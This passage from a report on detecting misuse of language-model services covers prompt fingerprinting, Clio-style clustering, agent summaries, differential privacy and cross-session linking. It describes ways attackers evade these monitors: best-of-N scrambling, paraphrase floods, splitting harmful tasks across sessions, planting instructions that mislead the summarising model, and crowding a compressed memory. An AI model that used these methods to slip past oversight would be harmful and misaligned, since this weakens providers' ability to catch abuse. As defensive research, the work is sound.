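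A fingerprint store shared across accounts removes the advantage of switching accounts, but one customer's queries can then match another's by accident. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises systems that judge a query by its similarity to a single earlier one, because harmless queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar. Requiring many similar queries reduces this risk but delays the alarm.

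A learned encoding can match altered pictures that a direct pixel comparison would miss. When Chen and colleagues disguised an attack with a neural network trained to make each picture look different, their encoder detected it 97 times on average, while pixel distance detected it 12 times. Hashes are faster to search and need no training, but their designers must anticipate which changes an attacker will make.

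Rejecting a query harms an honest customer less than a ban does, but it works only if the system catches nearly every query in the attack. Rejection can also reveal what other customers have sent. If the system checks pictures against a store shared between customers and rejects a new customer's first picture, that customer learns that someone else recently sent almost the same one. Attackers can also use rejections to find out how much they have to change a picture to avoid a match.

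A monitor that works after the fact must leave rejecting requests to the real-time filters, but it can alert a reviewer without the attacker knowing. It can also search earlier requests as well as new ones, so after finding the twentieth similar request, it can go back and flag the first, which looked unremarkable when it arrived.

### Why prompts are harder than pictures

Li and colleagues left language for future work, although they had borrowed their method from earlier programs that fingerprinted text to find plagiarism and spam. Nilsimsa, a text hash from that period, reappears in *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025). The hash slides a five-character window along the text, sorts the three-character combinations in each window into 256 counters, and uses one bit per counter to record whether it is above average. So two spam messages that differ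 by a few letters get nearly the same 256 bits.

Spammers want to send more or less the same message to everyone, and image attackers have to stay close to one original picture because people must still recognise it. But someone who wants a password-stealing program from a language model can send queries that don't resemble each other on the surface, because any wording will do if the model answers. Another language model can write hundreds of paraphrases in minutes.

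Misuse of a language model may also take fewer attempts than an image attack, and a jailbreak that works on the fifth attempt may leave too little repetition to notice. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient image attacks by keeping only some of the queries from their recordings. Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of attacks, depending on the type, with 50 queries left, and 31% to 100% with ten left.

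For the same reason, emptying the store every day is riskier with prompts. Even with daily emptying, the defence delayed the fastest image attack by three years, because that attack needed over a thousand queries and could make barely more than one a day without being rejected. A thief who stays just below a threshold of 20 similar prompts a day can send 300 rewordings in 16 days.

Harmless repetition is also much more common in text. A shop's software may send the same instructions with each of 10,000 customer emails, and developers rerun the same test prompts after every change to their code. Blacklight's rule of acting on a single match would flag most of this traffic.

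### Comparing prompts with refused prompts

The monitor can avoid flagging most honest repetition by storing fingerprints only of prompts that the filter or the model refused. This follows the advice of Zhang and colleagues to watch for near-duplicates of denied requests. They also suggest watching for prompts within a session that differ by only a few characters, which they link to attempts to extract memorised training data, and for a sudden surge of near-duplicate fingerprints, which they link to attempts to overload a service. Neither of these two signs therefore proves that someone is trying to get past a filter.

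A store of refused prompts can be small. If a provider receives 100 million prompts a day and its filter refuses 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic reports for its newer design, the store grows by 50,000 entries a day. At about 6,000 bytes each, embeddings of these prompts would take up some 300 megabytes a day, compared with over 600 gigabytes for all traffic. The provider can therefore use a fingerprint that matches paraphrases, and it doesn't have to keep one for the great majority of harmless prompts.

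The monitor should also compare answered prompts with this store before the prompts' text expires, at least for accounts with several recent refusals. In the password case, the 297 refusals show that someone is searching for a wording that the model will answer, and reviewers can see which wordings worked from the few similar prompts that it did answer.

Exact repeats and near-duplicates have different causes. Software that automatically retries after an error sends the same prompt again, and an exact hash is enough to recognise it. An attacker can also send one unchanged prompt many times, hoping that one attempt will produce the answer they want, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

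Best-of-N attacks can defeat word-based fingerprints even without paraphrasing. Suppose a script swaps letters in a random 30% of the words each time it sends a 200-word prompt. A three-word sequence from the prompt appears in two versions only if all three words are unchanged in both, which has a probability of 0.49³, or about 12%. The Jaccard similarity is therefore about 6%, and even the more sensitive banding from the previous section would match fewer than one pair in a thousand.

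Correcting the spelling before computing the fingerprint would restore many of the matches. A character-based hash like Nilsimsa might also work better, since a swapped letter affects only a few of its counters. An unusually high token count would reveal the scrambled text.

Templates can cause false alarms even in a store of refused prompts. For example, a hospital's software might ask the model every night to summarise 500 toxicology reports, and a filter might wrongly block 40 of them. The monitor would then count 40 refused near-duplicates from one account, twice the threshold in the password case. Removing the shared instructions before the comparison solves this, because the reports themselves are different.

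But many jailbreaks are templates too. Someone posts a long text designed to make the model break its rules, and each user adds their own request at the end. A monitor that automatically removes any text shared by many prompts would remove the jailbreak and keep only the requests. It is safer to remove only instructions the customer has registered, and to check even those for attacks first.

### Matching a list of known attacks

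Providers can also compare each prompt's fingerprint with those of published jailbreaks. This requires storing the least data about users, because the provider can discard the fingerprint after the comparison and keep only the result. The check could even work for customers with zero data retention, since it involves one prompt at a time.

A hash of the whole prompt would rarely match, because each user adds a different request. Hashing overlapping windows of words works better. If two people add different 15-word requests to the same 300-word jailbreak, their prompts have a Jaccard similarity of about 91%, and banding is practically certain to match them. An attacker could lower the similarity by adding 3,000 words of harmless text, so the monitor should measure how much of the known jailbreak appears in the prompt rather than the overall similarity.

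*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used a much simpler comparison to clean a dataset. It compared the first 150 characters of collected jailbreaks with those of 76 known ones, and removed 18 whose recorded dates were too early to be right. This was adequate for sorting text that nobody had tried to disguise. The paper didn't test the method as a defence, and it would fail as one if an attacker put a greeting at the front of the prompt.

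Lists of known jailbreaks also go out of date, and they can't include one that its inventor has kept private. The provider can learn from a match that a user copied a known attack, but that user may just be a curious teenager. It learns little about more capable attackers, who write their own.

### Evidence from language models

There appear to be no published tests of how well hashed fingerprints catch misuse in prompts, or of any detector built specifically for best-of-N attacks. Blacklight's detection rates can't replace such tests, because they depend on a similarity between queries that image attacks require but text attacks don't.

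The closest evidence comes from the six people who attacked the 2026 monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. It suggests that real attackers repeat themselves enough to help a defender. But that monitor also relies on a language model's judgement, so the result doesn't show how much matching alone would catch.

Some indirect evidence supports comparing prompts by meaning. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, plots the internal values that Llama-3-8B computes for different prompts. Jailbreak prompts were mostly close to harmful questions that models refuse. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also finds signs of jailbreaks in such values, consistently across several families of models. A monitor could plausibly use these values to match a disguised request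 with an earlier refused one, although neither paper tests this with hashed values.

The same plot shows where matching fails. When the researchers split a harmful question into smaller ones, most of the pieces were close to ordinary harmless questions, and they looked more harmless as the number of pieces grew. A two-dimensional plot distorts distances between such long lists of numbers, but the researchers also found the pieces much harder to classify than jailbreaks.

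Splitting questions into pieces was more successful than jailbreaking against GPT-5, the best-protected model tested. On 50 difficult biology questions, attackers got 1.3% right by asking directly, 18.7% with the best jailbreak and 50.6% by splitting the questions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, splitting and the best jailbreak did about equally well. The pieces needn't resemble each other or any refused prompt, so a monitor has to infer the user's goal to connect them.

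## Finding misuse in summaries and clusters of conversations

Two of the password thief's prompts may share almost no words, yet both can be described as requests for a program that steals saved passwords. A monitor can therefore have a language model describe each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details, and then group similar descriptions. Analysts start from the groups, and in some arrangements they see only the groups.

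The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, and uses it to study how people use Claude and to find misuse.

### How Clio works

1. Software draws a sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow it with a yes-or-no question that a model answers for each conversation, such as whether it relates to a US election.
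2. A small, cheap model extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets. One is the user's request, in at most two sentences. Another is a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. The instructions tell the model to omit all proper nouns but to be specific about anything harmful.
3. Software computes a 768-number embedding of each description of a request.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
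5. Software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
6. A larger model reads 50 random descriptions from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence summary that set the cluster apart.
7. A model rates how well each summary protects privacy, from 1 (points to a person or small group) to 5 (no identifying detail), and software removes those rated 1 or 2.
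8. A model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

Anthropic keeps the value of k secret because knowing it would help attackers estimate how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming their own cluster.

Comparing descriptions of conversations gets around many of the disguises that defeat fingerprints. If a script scrambles letters in the password request, the model will probably still describe it as a request for a password-stealing program. But a model has to read every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the second step. At that rate, processing ten million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 a day, which is far more than hashing but affordable for a large provider.

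### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations, covering 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the topics and to Claude's evasiveness in both writing and analysing the conversations. Both tests measured sorting into broad topics, which is easier than telling a break-in from an authorised security test.

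Anthropic's staff also checked descriptions of real conversations. They judged 93 of 100 descriptions accurate in a random sample and 98 of 100 among conversations that safety classifiers had flagged. Most errors came from long conversations that covered several topics, where the model left out some requests but usually kept the most harmful ones. About 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

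Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a type of misuse is. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic may be split across several. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover multiple topics. A cluster may therefore double in a week only because the conversations were split differently. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to see what each category contains.

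The labels can also exaggerate harm. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that describe harm, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one, so it might label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to let the model answer that nothing is notable. A safety team can tolerate some exaggeration in a list of leads, but it shouldn't treat a cluster's title as evidence against the accounts in it.

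### Coordinated abuse and classifier errors

Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse that Clio helped uncover. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and working together, and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, investigators traced an unusual volume of traffic to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

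Simple text matching would have missed several of these operations because of the formats they used. But the researchers don't estimate how many similar operations Clio missed, so its recall is unknown.

The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They clustered 500,000 conversations and compared the share of each cluster that the classifiers had flagged with the cluster's average concern score from step 2. The two mostly rose together, with a correlation of 0.71, and the exceptions showed where the classifiers went wrong.

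Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores. They included programming questions related to security, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and requests for help with CVs, which may have been flagged because they contain so much personal information. Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

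The concern score also comes from a model. Its ranking of 200 conversations had a correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' ranking, which is good but leaves room for error. When the score and the classifier's result conflict, engineers still need to read some examples to find out which is wrong.

### Research use and safety use

The privacy protections in steps 5 and 7 apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. Anthropic drops them when it looks for misuse.

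| | Research use | Safety use |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts see | Cluster titles, summaries and counts | Clusters, and individual conversations where policy allows |
| Minimum group sizes | Yes | No |
| Automated privacy check of summaries | Yes | No |
| Link to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who has access | Researchers, including some outside Anthropic | A small number of authorised staff |

Anthropic tells users that, in research use, its employees have no access to raw conversations and it never analyses a specific person's behaviour. That promise doesn't cover safety use, which aims to identify the accounts behind a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues say that staff still review the conversations before acting, and that no account loses access automatically because of its cluster. Anthropic excludes some customers from the analysis altogether, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention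 agreements.

The password case shows why the safety team needs different rules. All 300 rewordings come from one account, so a research run would discard their cluster for having too few accounts, while a safety run would keep it.

Research can still provide leads. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Some clusters revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, and the company passes such findings to its safety team in aggregate form. These findings don't identify accounts, so the team would have to run its own search to find those responsible.

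### Summaries of summaries for agents

Clio compares many users but reveals little about what each user does over time. That became a problem in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, but thousands of such requests from the same user may be a sign of a click farm, which makes money by faking clicks on advertisements.

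*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. Each interaction can include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a model first summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in a few hundred tokens. Several hundred summaries fit into one prompt, from which a model writes a report, usually on a single user. The report breaks down the types of activity, assesses possible harm and cites representative interactions.

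The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines which reports people read. A reviewer who finds a report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others, in case the model cited only interactions that support its conclusion.

The model's instructions are to flag known harms from a list, along with anything else that looks clearly harmful. The open-ended part let the system catch attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

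Human raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the reports on users but published no figures. Results were less encouraging in an outside test, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), which found that language models monitoring computer-using agents were right 72% of the time on average, and that hierarchical summaries improved this by at most 4%. Both results can hold because a model can describe a series of clicks correctly and still fail to recognise it as fraud.

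### What private detail survives

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage of Clio, using 5,000 conversations and the automated check from step 7. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. Of the model's descriptions of those 5,000 conversations, 1.5% did. None of the final cluster summaries scored below 4. In testing, the check was right on 98% of 1,237 examples.

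These figures depend on what counts as private. A disease, an age and a symptom may not identify a patient separately, but together they may be enough for someone who knows the patient. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) ran their own copy of Clio on 100 invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. When the copy used Claude models, 49% of the descriptions still revealed the patient's disease, 53% the gender and 22% the age.

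The researchers then simulated an outsider who knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and who can read the published cluster summaries. The outsider plants conversations similar to the patient's, so that they land in the same cluster, and hides instructions in them for the model that writes the summary. The outsider identified the correct disease for 39% of patients when Clio ran on Claude models and for 81% when it ran on Qwen models. An educated guess without the summaries was right for 22%.

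Those tests used about 1,000 conversations. In a set of 100,000 conversations, the planted ones rarely ended up next to the right patient. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version succeeded for only 2% of patients, but every answer it produced was correct.

Planted conversations also defeat minimum group sizes, because the attacker supplies the missing members. The automated check found nothing unacceptable in any of 163 summaries that had leaked a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score.

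Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and random sampling would have to select the planted conversations. Sampling is a strong defence, because a study that draws one conversation in a thousand will almost certainly miss the target's. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn of a study's design in advance. A privacy team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's clusters and failed. The team worked with finished clusters, so it didn't test planted conversations.

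The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Higher minimums hide more misuse from anyone who sees only the research results, but they don't hide small groups completely if the categories are fixed. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high".

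A safety team doesn't publish its clusters, so an outsider can't learn a patient's disease from them. But a misuser could hide from the team by planting instructions in their own conversation that tell the model to describe a break-in as homework. Clio's prompts are public, whereas Sumers and colleagues keep their exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder. They also apply the same access rules to summaries as to the original text, which seems right given how much detail the descriptions in *CLIOPATRA* retained.

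### Differential privacy and the lone attacker

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, rather than relying on a model to leave out private details. Any given result must be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data, so a reader of the results can't learn much about whether that conversation took place.

Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results,

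Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε limits how much one conversation can change the odds, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ allows for a very small chance that this limit fails. A common way to meet the definition is to add random noise to every count before releasing it.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many conversations were about making a certain poison. The true answer is either zero or one, and the software adds noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The noise can make the published count negative.

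| Published count | Chance if nobody asked | Chance if one attacker asked |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 17% | 6% |
| 0 | 46% | 17% |
| 1 | 17% | 46% |
| 2 | 6% | 17% |

A published count of 1 is only e, or about 2.7, times more likely if the attacker exists than if there is none. An analyst who had put the chance of an attacker at one in 1,000 would raise it to about one in 370, and no published count could justify raising it further. The noise limits what the analyst can learn about a single poisoner because it protects everyone in the data equally, including the patients whose privacy it is meant to keep from curious readers.

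*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding unusual cases and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks". It suggests counting outliers instead of identifying them, which could reveal a surge of 500 suspicious conversations without revealing whose they were. According to *DPOAD* (2022), researchers detecting anomalies under differential privacy have generally had to weaken the definition of privacy, for example by protecting ordinary records more strictly than anomalous ones.

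A large campaign is easier to see if the guarantee protects only single conversations. The count for the thief's 300 rewordings will then almost certainly be within five of the true number. If the guarantee protects everything that one user does, up to 300 conversations, the noise has to be 300 times as wide, which makes the whole campaign as hard to see as the one question about poison.

### Differentially private versions of Clio

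In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built the first differentially private system of this type at Google. It guarantees privacy for each conversation, not for each user. It finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For the rest, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The second model never sees the conversations, so instructions planted in them can't reach it directly.

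Urania's summaries lose much of their detail. Between the weakest and strictest privacy settings tested, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The overlap with the topics found by an ordinary, Clio-like system fell from 0.723 to 0.078, where 1 would be complete overlap. In one example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An analyst could easily miss a cluster of conversations about stealing passwords if it had a title that broad.

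Even the strictest setting has a total ε of 5 when the privacy loss from choosing the keyword list is included. In the worst case, one conversation could change the odds by a factor of 148. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at the much weaker setting of ε = 25. With Claude models, 48% of the diseases they extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio.

Google has since used the method on its own products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies Urania to users' prompts to study how people use image tools, not to look for misuse.

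*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Google design that keeps more detail. It sorts conversations into categories on several attributes at once and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On a public collection of conversations, its accuracy on factual questions about the data was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. Rare categories still tend to fall below the privacy threshold, so a model uses general knowledge to suggest ones that are likely missing. This can restore a known type of fraud to the list, but probably not one that nobody has thought of. The design also performs poorly on questions about long sequences of changing topics, and a harmful project split into steps might look like such a sequence.

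Differential privacy suits totals that a provider wants to publish or share with competitors, such as the rough number of fraud attempts per month. A safety team that has to find particular accounts needs the data without the noise that differential privacy adds.

### When to use summaries and clusters

Clustering is most useful when nobody knows what the misuse will look like, because classifiers require examples of what to look for and fingerprints only match earlier prompts. Anthropic ran Clio after releasing its computer use feature and in the months before the 2024 US elections, when it expected problems it couldn't list in advance. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit.

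Clustering is a poor way to find a single dangerous conversation, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the minimum group size doesn't solve this, because k-means puts every conversation into some cluster. If one request for help with a weapon lands among 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions, it has only a 5% chance of being among the 50 descriptions the naming model reads. Even if it is, the title is supposed to reflect most of the cluster, so it would probably leave the request out. A score for each conversation, like Clio's concern score, is better suited to finding such cases.

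Summaries also require a model to process the full text at least once. A provider could summarize the text while it is still in memory and then delete it, but the provider would be keeping a description of the customer's work, which a strict zero-retention agreement would probably forbid. The provider would also have to choose its questions in advance, because it couldn't use a model to answer new ones about deleted text.

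Clio-style clusters and hierarchical summaries detect different patterns. Clusters reveal many accounts doing the same thing, such as the network that asked for search keywords. They tend to separate the steps of a single attack, since mapping a computer network might be grouped with system administration and testing passwords with software development. A hierarchical summary of one account's activity can show those steps together if the attacker used only that account.

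## Connecting sessions and accounts

An attacker who spreads a project over ten accounts leaves ten short histories, each of which may look harmless. To detect the project, a monitoring system has to link the sessions that belong to one actor and carry information from each session to the next. But if it wrongly merges the records of two strangers, their combined activity may look like convincing evidence of misuse by a single person.

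### Correlators and the people they wrongly join

No correlator identifies a person. A user ID comes closest because it requires someone to log in or present a key, but it links sessions only to an account, not to the person typing.

| Correlator | How firmly it ties sessions to one actor | Whom it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|
| User ID or API key | Firmly, until somebody shares or steals it | Colleagues with one login; all users of an app that runs on one key; a thief and the key's owner |
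| Payment method | Firmly for an ordinary bank card, weakly for disposable virtual cards | Departments of a company, or members of a family, that pay with one card |
| Device fingerprint (a combination of traits such as browser version, screen size and fonts) | Fairly firmly for people who use a website, weakly for scripts on rented servers | Staff with identically configured office laptops |
| IP address | Weakly, because addresses change and attackers can rent others | Everyone on an office, campus or mobile network |
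| Timing | Firmly enough to show that accounts share software | Keys among which a company divides its own work |
| Prompt template | Weakly by itself | Strangers who use the same open-source tool or copied a prompt from the same forum |

Attackers can pay to get around most of these identifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from the previous eight months, describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These accounts could have looked like thousands of unrelated people to a monitor that checked IDs, cards and addresses separately. Each new identity still costs something, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests that providers raise that cost with stricter identity or payment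 checks.

Even a rare coincidence produces many false links, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a signal matches by chance in one unrelated pair in a million, it wrongly links about 500,000 pairs. Requiring two such signals would leave less than one false link on average if the signals were independent. But they aren't independent for colleagues, since people who share an office network often share a company card and a prompt template too.

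Chains of links make this worse. If accounts A and B share a payment card, and B and C share a campus network, software that merges all linked accounts will group A with C even though they have nothing in common. After enough such links, it will treat a whole university as one suspect. It is safer to record how strong each link is, combine evidence only across strong links, and show the weak ones to a reviewer who is already looking at an alert.

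### Linking accounts by timing

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for linking accounts using only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. The method detects patterns in how software chooses which account sends the next request.

Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 API keys and always take the next key from one list. At most eight keys are busy at any moment, and when one falls idle, another soon becomes busy. The total therefore stays nearly constant. With 40 unrelated customers, it would rise and fall by chance. Khilar measures the difference with the occupancy ratio

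R = Var(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(Xₘ))

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key i, m is the number of keys, and Var is the variance over time.

For example, if two keys are each busy half the time with one request, each has a variance of 0.25, so the denominator of R is 0.5. If the keys are independent, the variance of their total is also 0.5, and R is 1. If they take turns exactly, one request is always in progress, so the total never varies and R is 0. If they are always busy at the same time, the total switches between 0 and 2, which gives it a variance of 1, and R is 2.

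This kind of evidence works best for extending a list of suspects. In Khilar's earlier work, a test based on the content of prompts identified only 12% to 31% of the accounts in a campaign. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the timing method ranked the others within 20 minutes, in tests that included up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service. For several types of account-switching software, the chance that a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one was between 92% and 100%. At 92%, an average of 240 out of 3,000 unrelated accounts would still rank above a campaign account, so reviewers can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but not to justify a ban.

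Searching without initial suspects was less successful. The search failed to find artificial campaigns that Khilar had added to the commercial service's records, although the detectors did identify two real networks, of 46 and 56 accounts, that were forwarding other people's requests. An honest company that spreads one queue of work over ten keys also looks exactly like a campaign, because timing can show that accounts share software but not what the software is for. The method's great advantage is privacy, since it doesn't need prompts.

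### Linking accounts by content

The real-time monitor built by Brown and colleagues uses embeddings to cluster requests by subject, regardless of who sent them. For each cluster, it keeps a list of the most suspicious requests, without exact duplicates, and a language model reads them together. A monitor that works after the fact could do the same with a larger model and more material.

In the researchers' two-month attack exercise, people could split a project across neighbouring clusters by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, so the researchers had the monitor check several related clusters for each request.

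This method finds groups of people who make similar requests but may never have met. If 200 students attempt the same hacking exercise for a course, their requests will probably land in the same clusters and may look like one large operation. The monitor therefore needs another correlator, or a human reviewer, before treating such a group as a single actor.

### Ways to carry evidence forward

If related sessions have been correctly grouped, the simplest design is still to judge each session separately and raise an alert if any looks harmful. This requires storing only the verdicts, but it misses a harmful project whose parts all look harmless.

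A compressed memory keeps the actor's most suspicious messages, perhaps 20 of them, and drops the rest. A language model then evaluates whether those messages together amount to an attack. This works only if the important messages look suspicious enough to keep, but a message's importance may not be clear until later. For example, harmless-looking code from March may matter only because of something the same person obtains in May.

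*Magnet*, a paper from August 2026 by Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman, proposes a checklist. For each type of attack, experts list in advance the capabilities it requires, each of which is a usable part of the harmful whole. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks the capabilities that those answers supplied. The detector raises an alert when the actor has collected a set fraction of any list.

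The detector combines sessions with a bitwise OR, so an item counts as ticked if it was ticked in any session. Suppose a checklist has five items, A to E, and the threshold is 60%.

| Session | What the answers supplied | Ticks for this session | Combined ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item A | 10000 | 10000 |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 00000 | 10000 |
| 3 | Item C | 00100 | 10100 |
| 4 | Item A again | 10000 | 10100 |
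| 5 | Item D | 00010 | 10110 |

After session 5 the actor has three of the five items, so the detector raises an alert that lists them. Neither session 2 nor the repeat in session 4 changed the strength of the evidence.

Isak and Dressman's checklist covers only what the model supplied, so refused requests don't tick any items. The password thief's 297 refusals would leave the checklist empty, and the version that got through might tick only one item. Fingerprints are better at catching that kind of probing, while a checklist is better at catching someone who asks once for each of several different things.

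The combined ticks also never decrease, which is a problem for honest customers with long histories. Suppose each harmless session has an independent 0.5% chance of ticking any given item. After 30 sessions, an honest customer has about a 2% chance of having at least three of the five items ticked. After 300 sessions, the chance is about 92%. A provider could date each tick and let it expire, but an attacker could wait for old ticks to disappear.

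Wrong joins are especially harmful with this method. If two colleagues share an account and each has obtained two items the other hasn't, all for legitimate reasons, combining their checklists with OR produces a single actor with four of the five items. If a whole campus network were treated as one actor, its checklist would soon be full.

### How well the checklist worked

Isak and Dressman first tested whether splitting a task helps attackers. They chose two tasks, making a phishing kit and making a Molotov cocktail, and had experts divide each into parts. They then gave the parts to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a new session. In the last case, software passed along only the outputs that a later part needed, and the model saw nothing else from earlier sessions. They ran each combination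 of model, task and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

A language model judged a run successful if the combined outputs met at least half the criteria for the task. The average success rate rose from 18.7% with one prompt to 26% when the task was split within one conversation and 37.4% when it was split over separate sessions, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions, which supports the explanation that the models no longer recognised the goal.

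Results varied widely around the averages. Splitting the task didn't noticeably help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the criteria for the Molotov cocktail in any form of delivery. The scoring was also slightly lenient, because two of the eight criteria for the phishing kit required only that something be absent, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes met those without producing any part of the kit.

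The researchers then compared the three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios. These were a balanced mix of attacks and other material, which came from failed attacks and a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
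| Compressed memory of 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Capability checklist (Magnet) | 75.0% | About 95%, calculated from the other two figures | 84.0% |

Most of the gain came from having any memory. The checklist's recall was three percentage points higher than the compressed memory's. That is about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks, a difference that could easily be chance. The precision figures also come from test data with far more misuse than real traffic.

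In another test, the researchers repeated one session's messages up to 25 times to see whether an attacker could crowd the important messages out of the compressed memory. They measured recall on a sample of 100 attacks.

| Copies of the repeated session | Recall with compressed memory | Recall with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
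| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed memory did as well as the checklist at five copies and better at 15, but its performance fell sharply at 20. It holds 20 messages, so 20 copies of one message can fill it. Removing duplicates before choosing the messages, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, would probably prevent much of this, at least until the attacker started rewording the copies. The rest of the variation looks like noise. Without any extra copies, the compressed memory caught 59% of attacks in this sample and 72% in the main comparison.

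Isak and Dressman also say in their introduction that harmless sessions dilute the evidence in a compressed memory. Their experiment doesn't support this, since adding harmless sessions to the attacks barely changed any detector's F1 score.

They acknowledge several other limits. They studied only two kinds of harm, with few runs per model, and chose the 50% threshold and the equal weighting of criteria by convention. Their attackers kept to one user ID, didn't adapt to the detector, and didn't send each part of a task to whichever model was most likely to answer it. They left out models that remember earlier sessions. They suggest payment methods, devices and IP addresses only as correlators to try in future. A checklist finds only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, as was the case for both test tasks.

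### A benchmark for memory across sessions

The compressed memory in that comparison imitates a design from Azarafrooz (2026), *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*. Azarafrooz's version, however, keeps 50 messages chosen by how surprising they are, while Isak and Dressman kept the 20 most similar to descriptions of harmful capabilities. Azarafrooz's attackers mostly try to make a company's AI agent break its rules, for example by getting a customer service agent to reveal internal systems, whereas Isak and Dressman's try to extract harmful material from a model.

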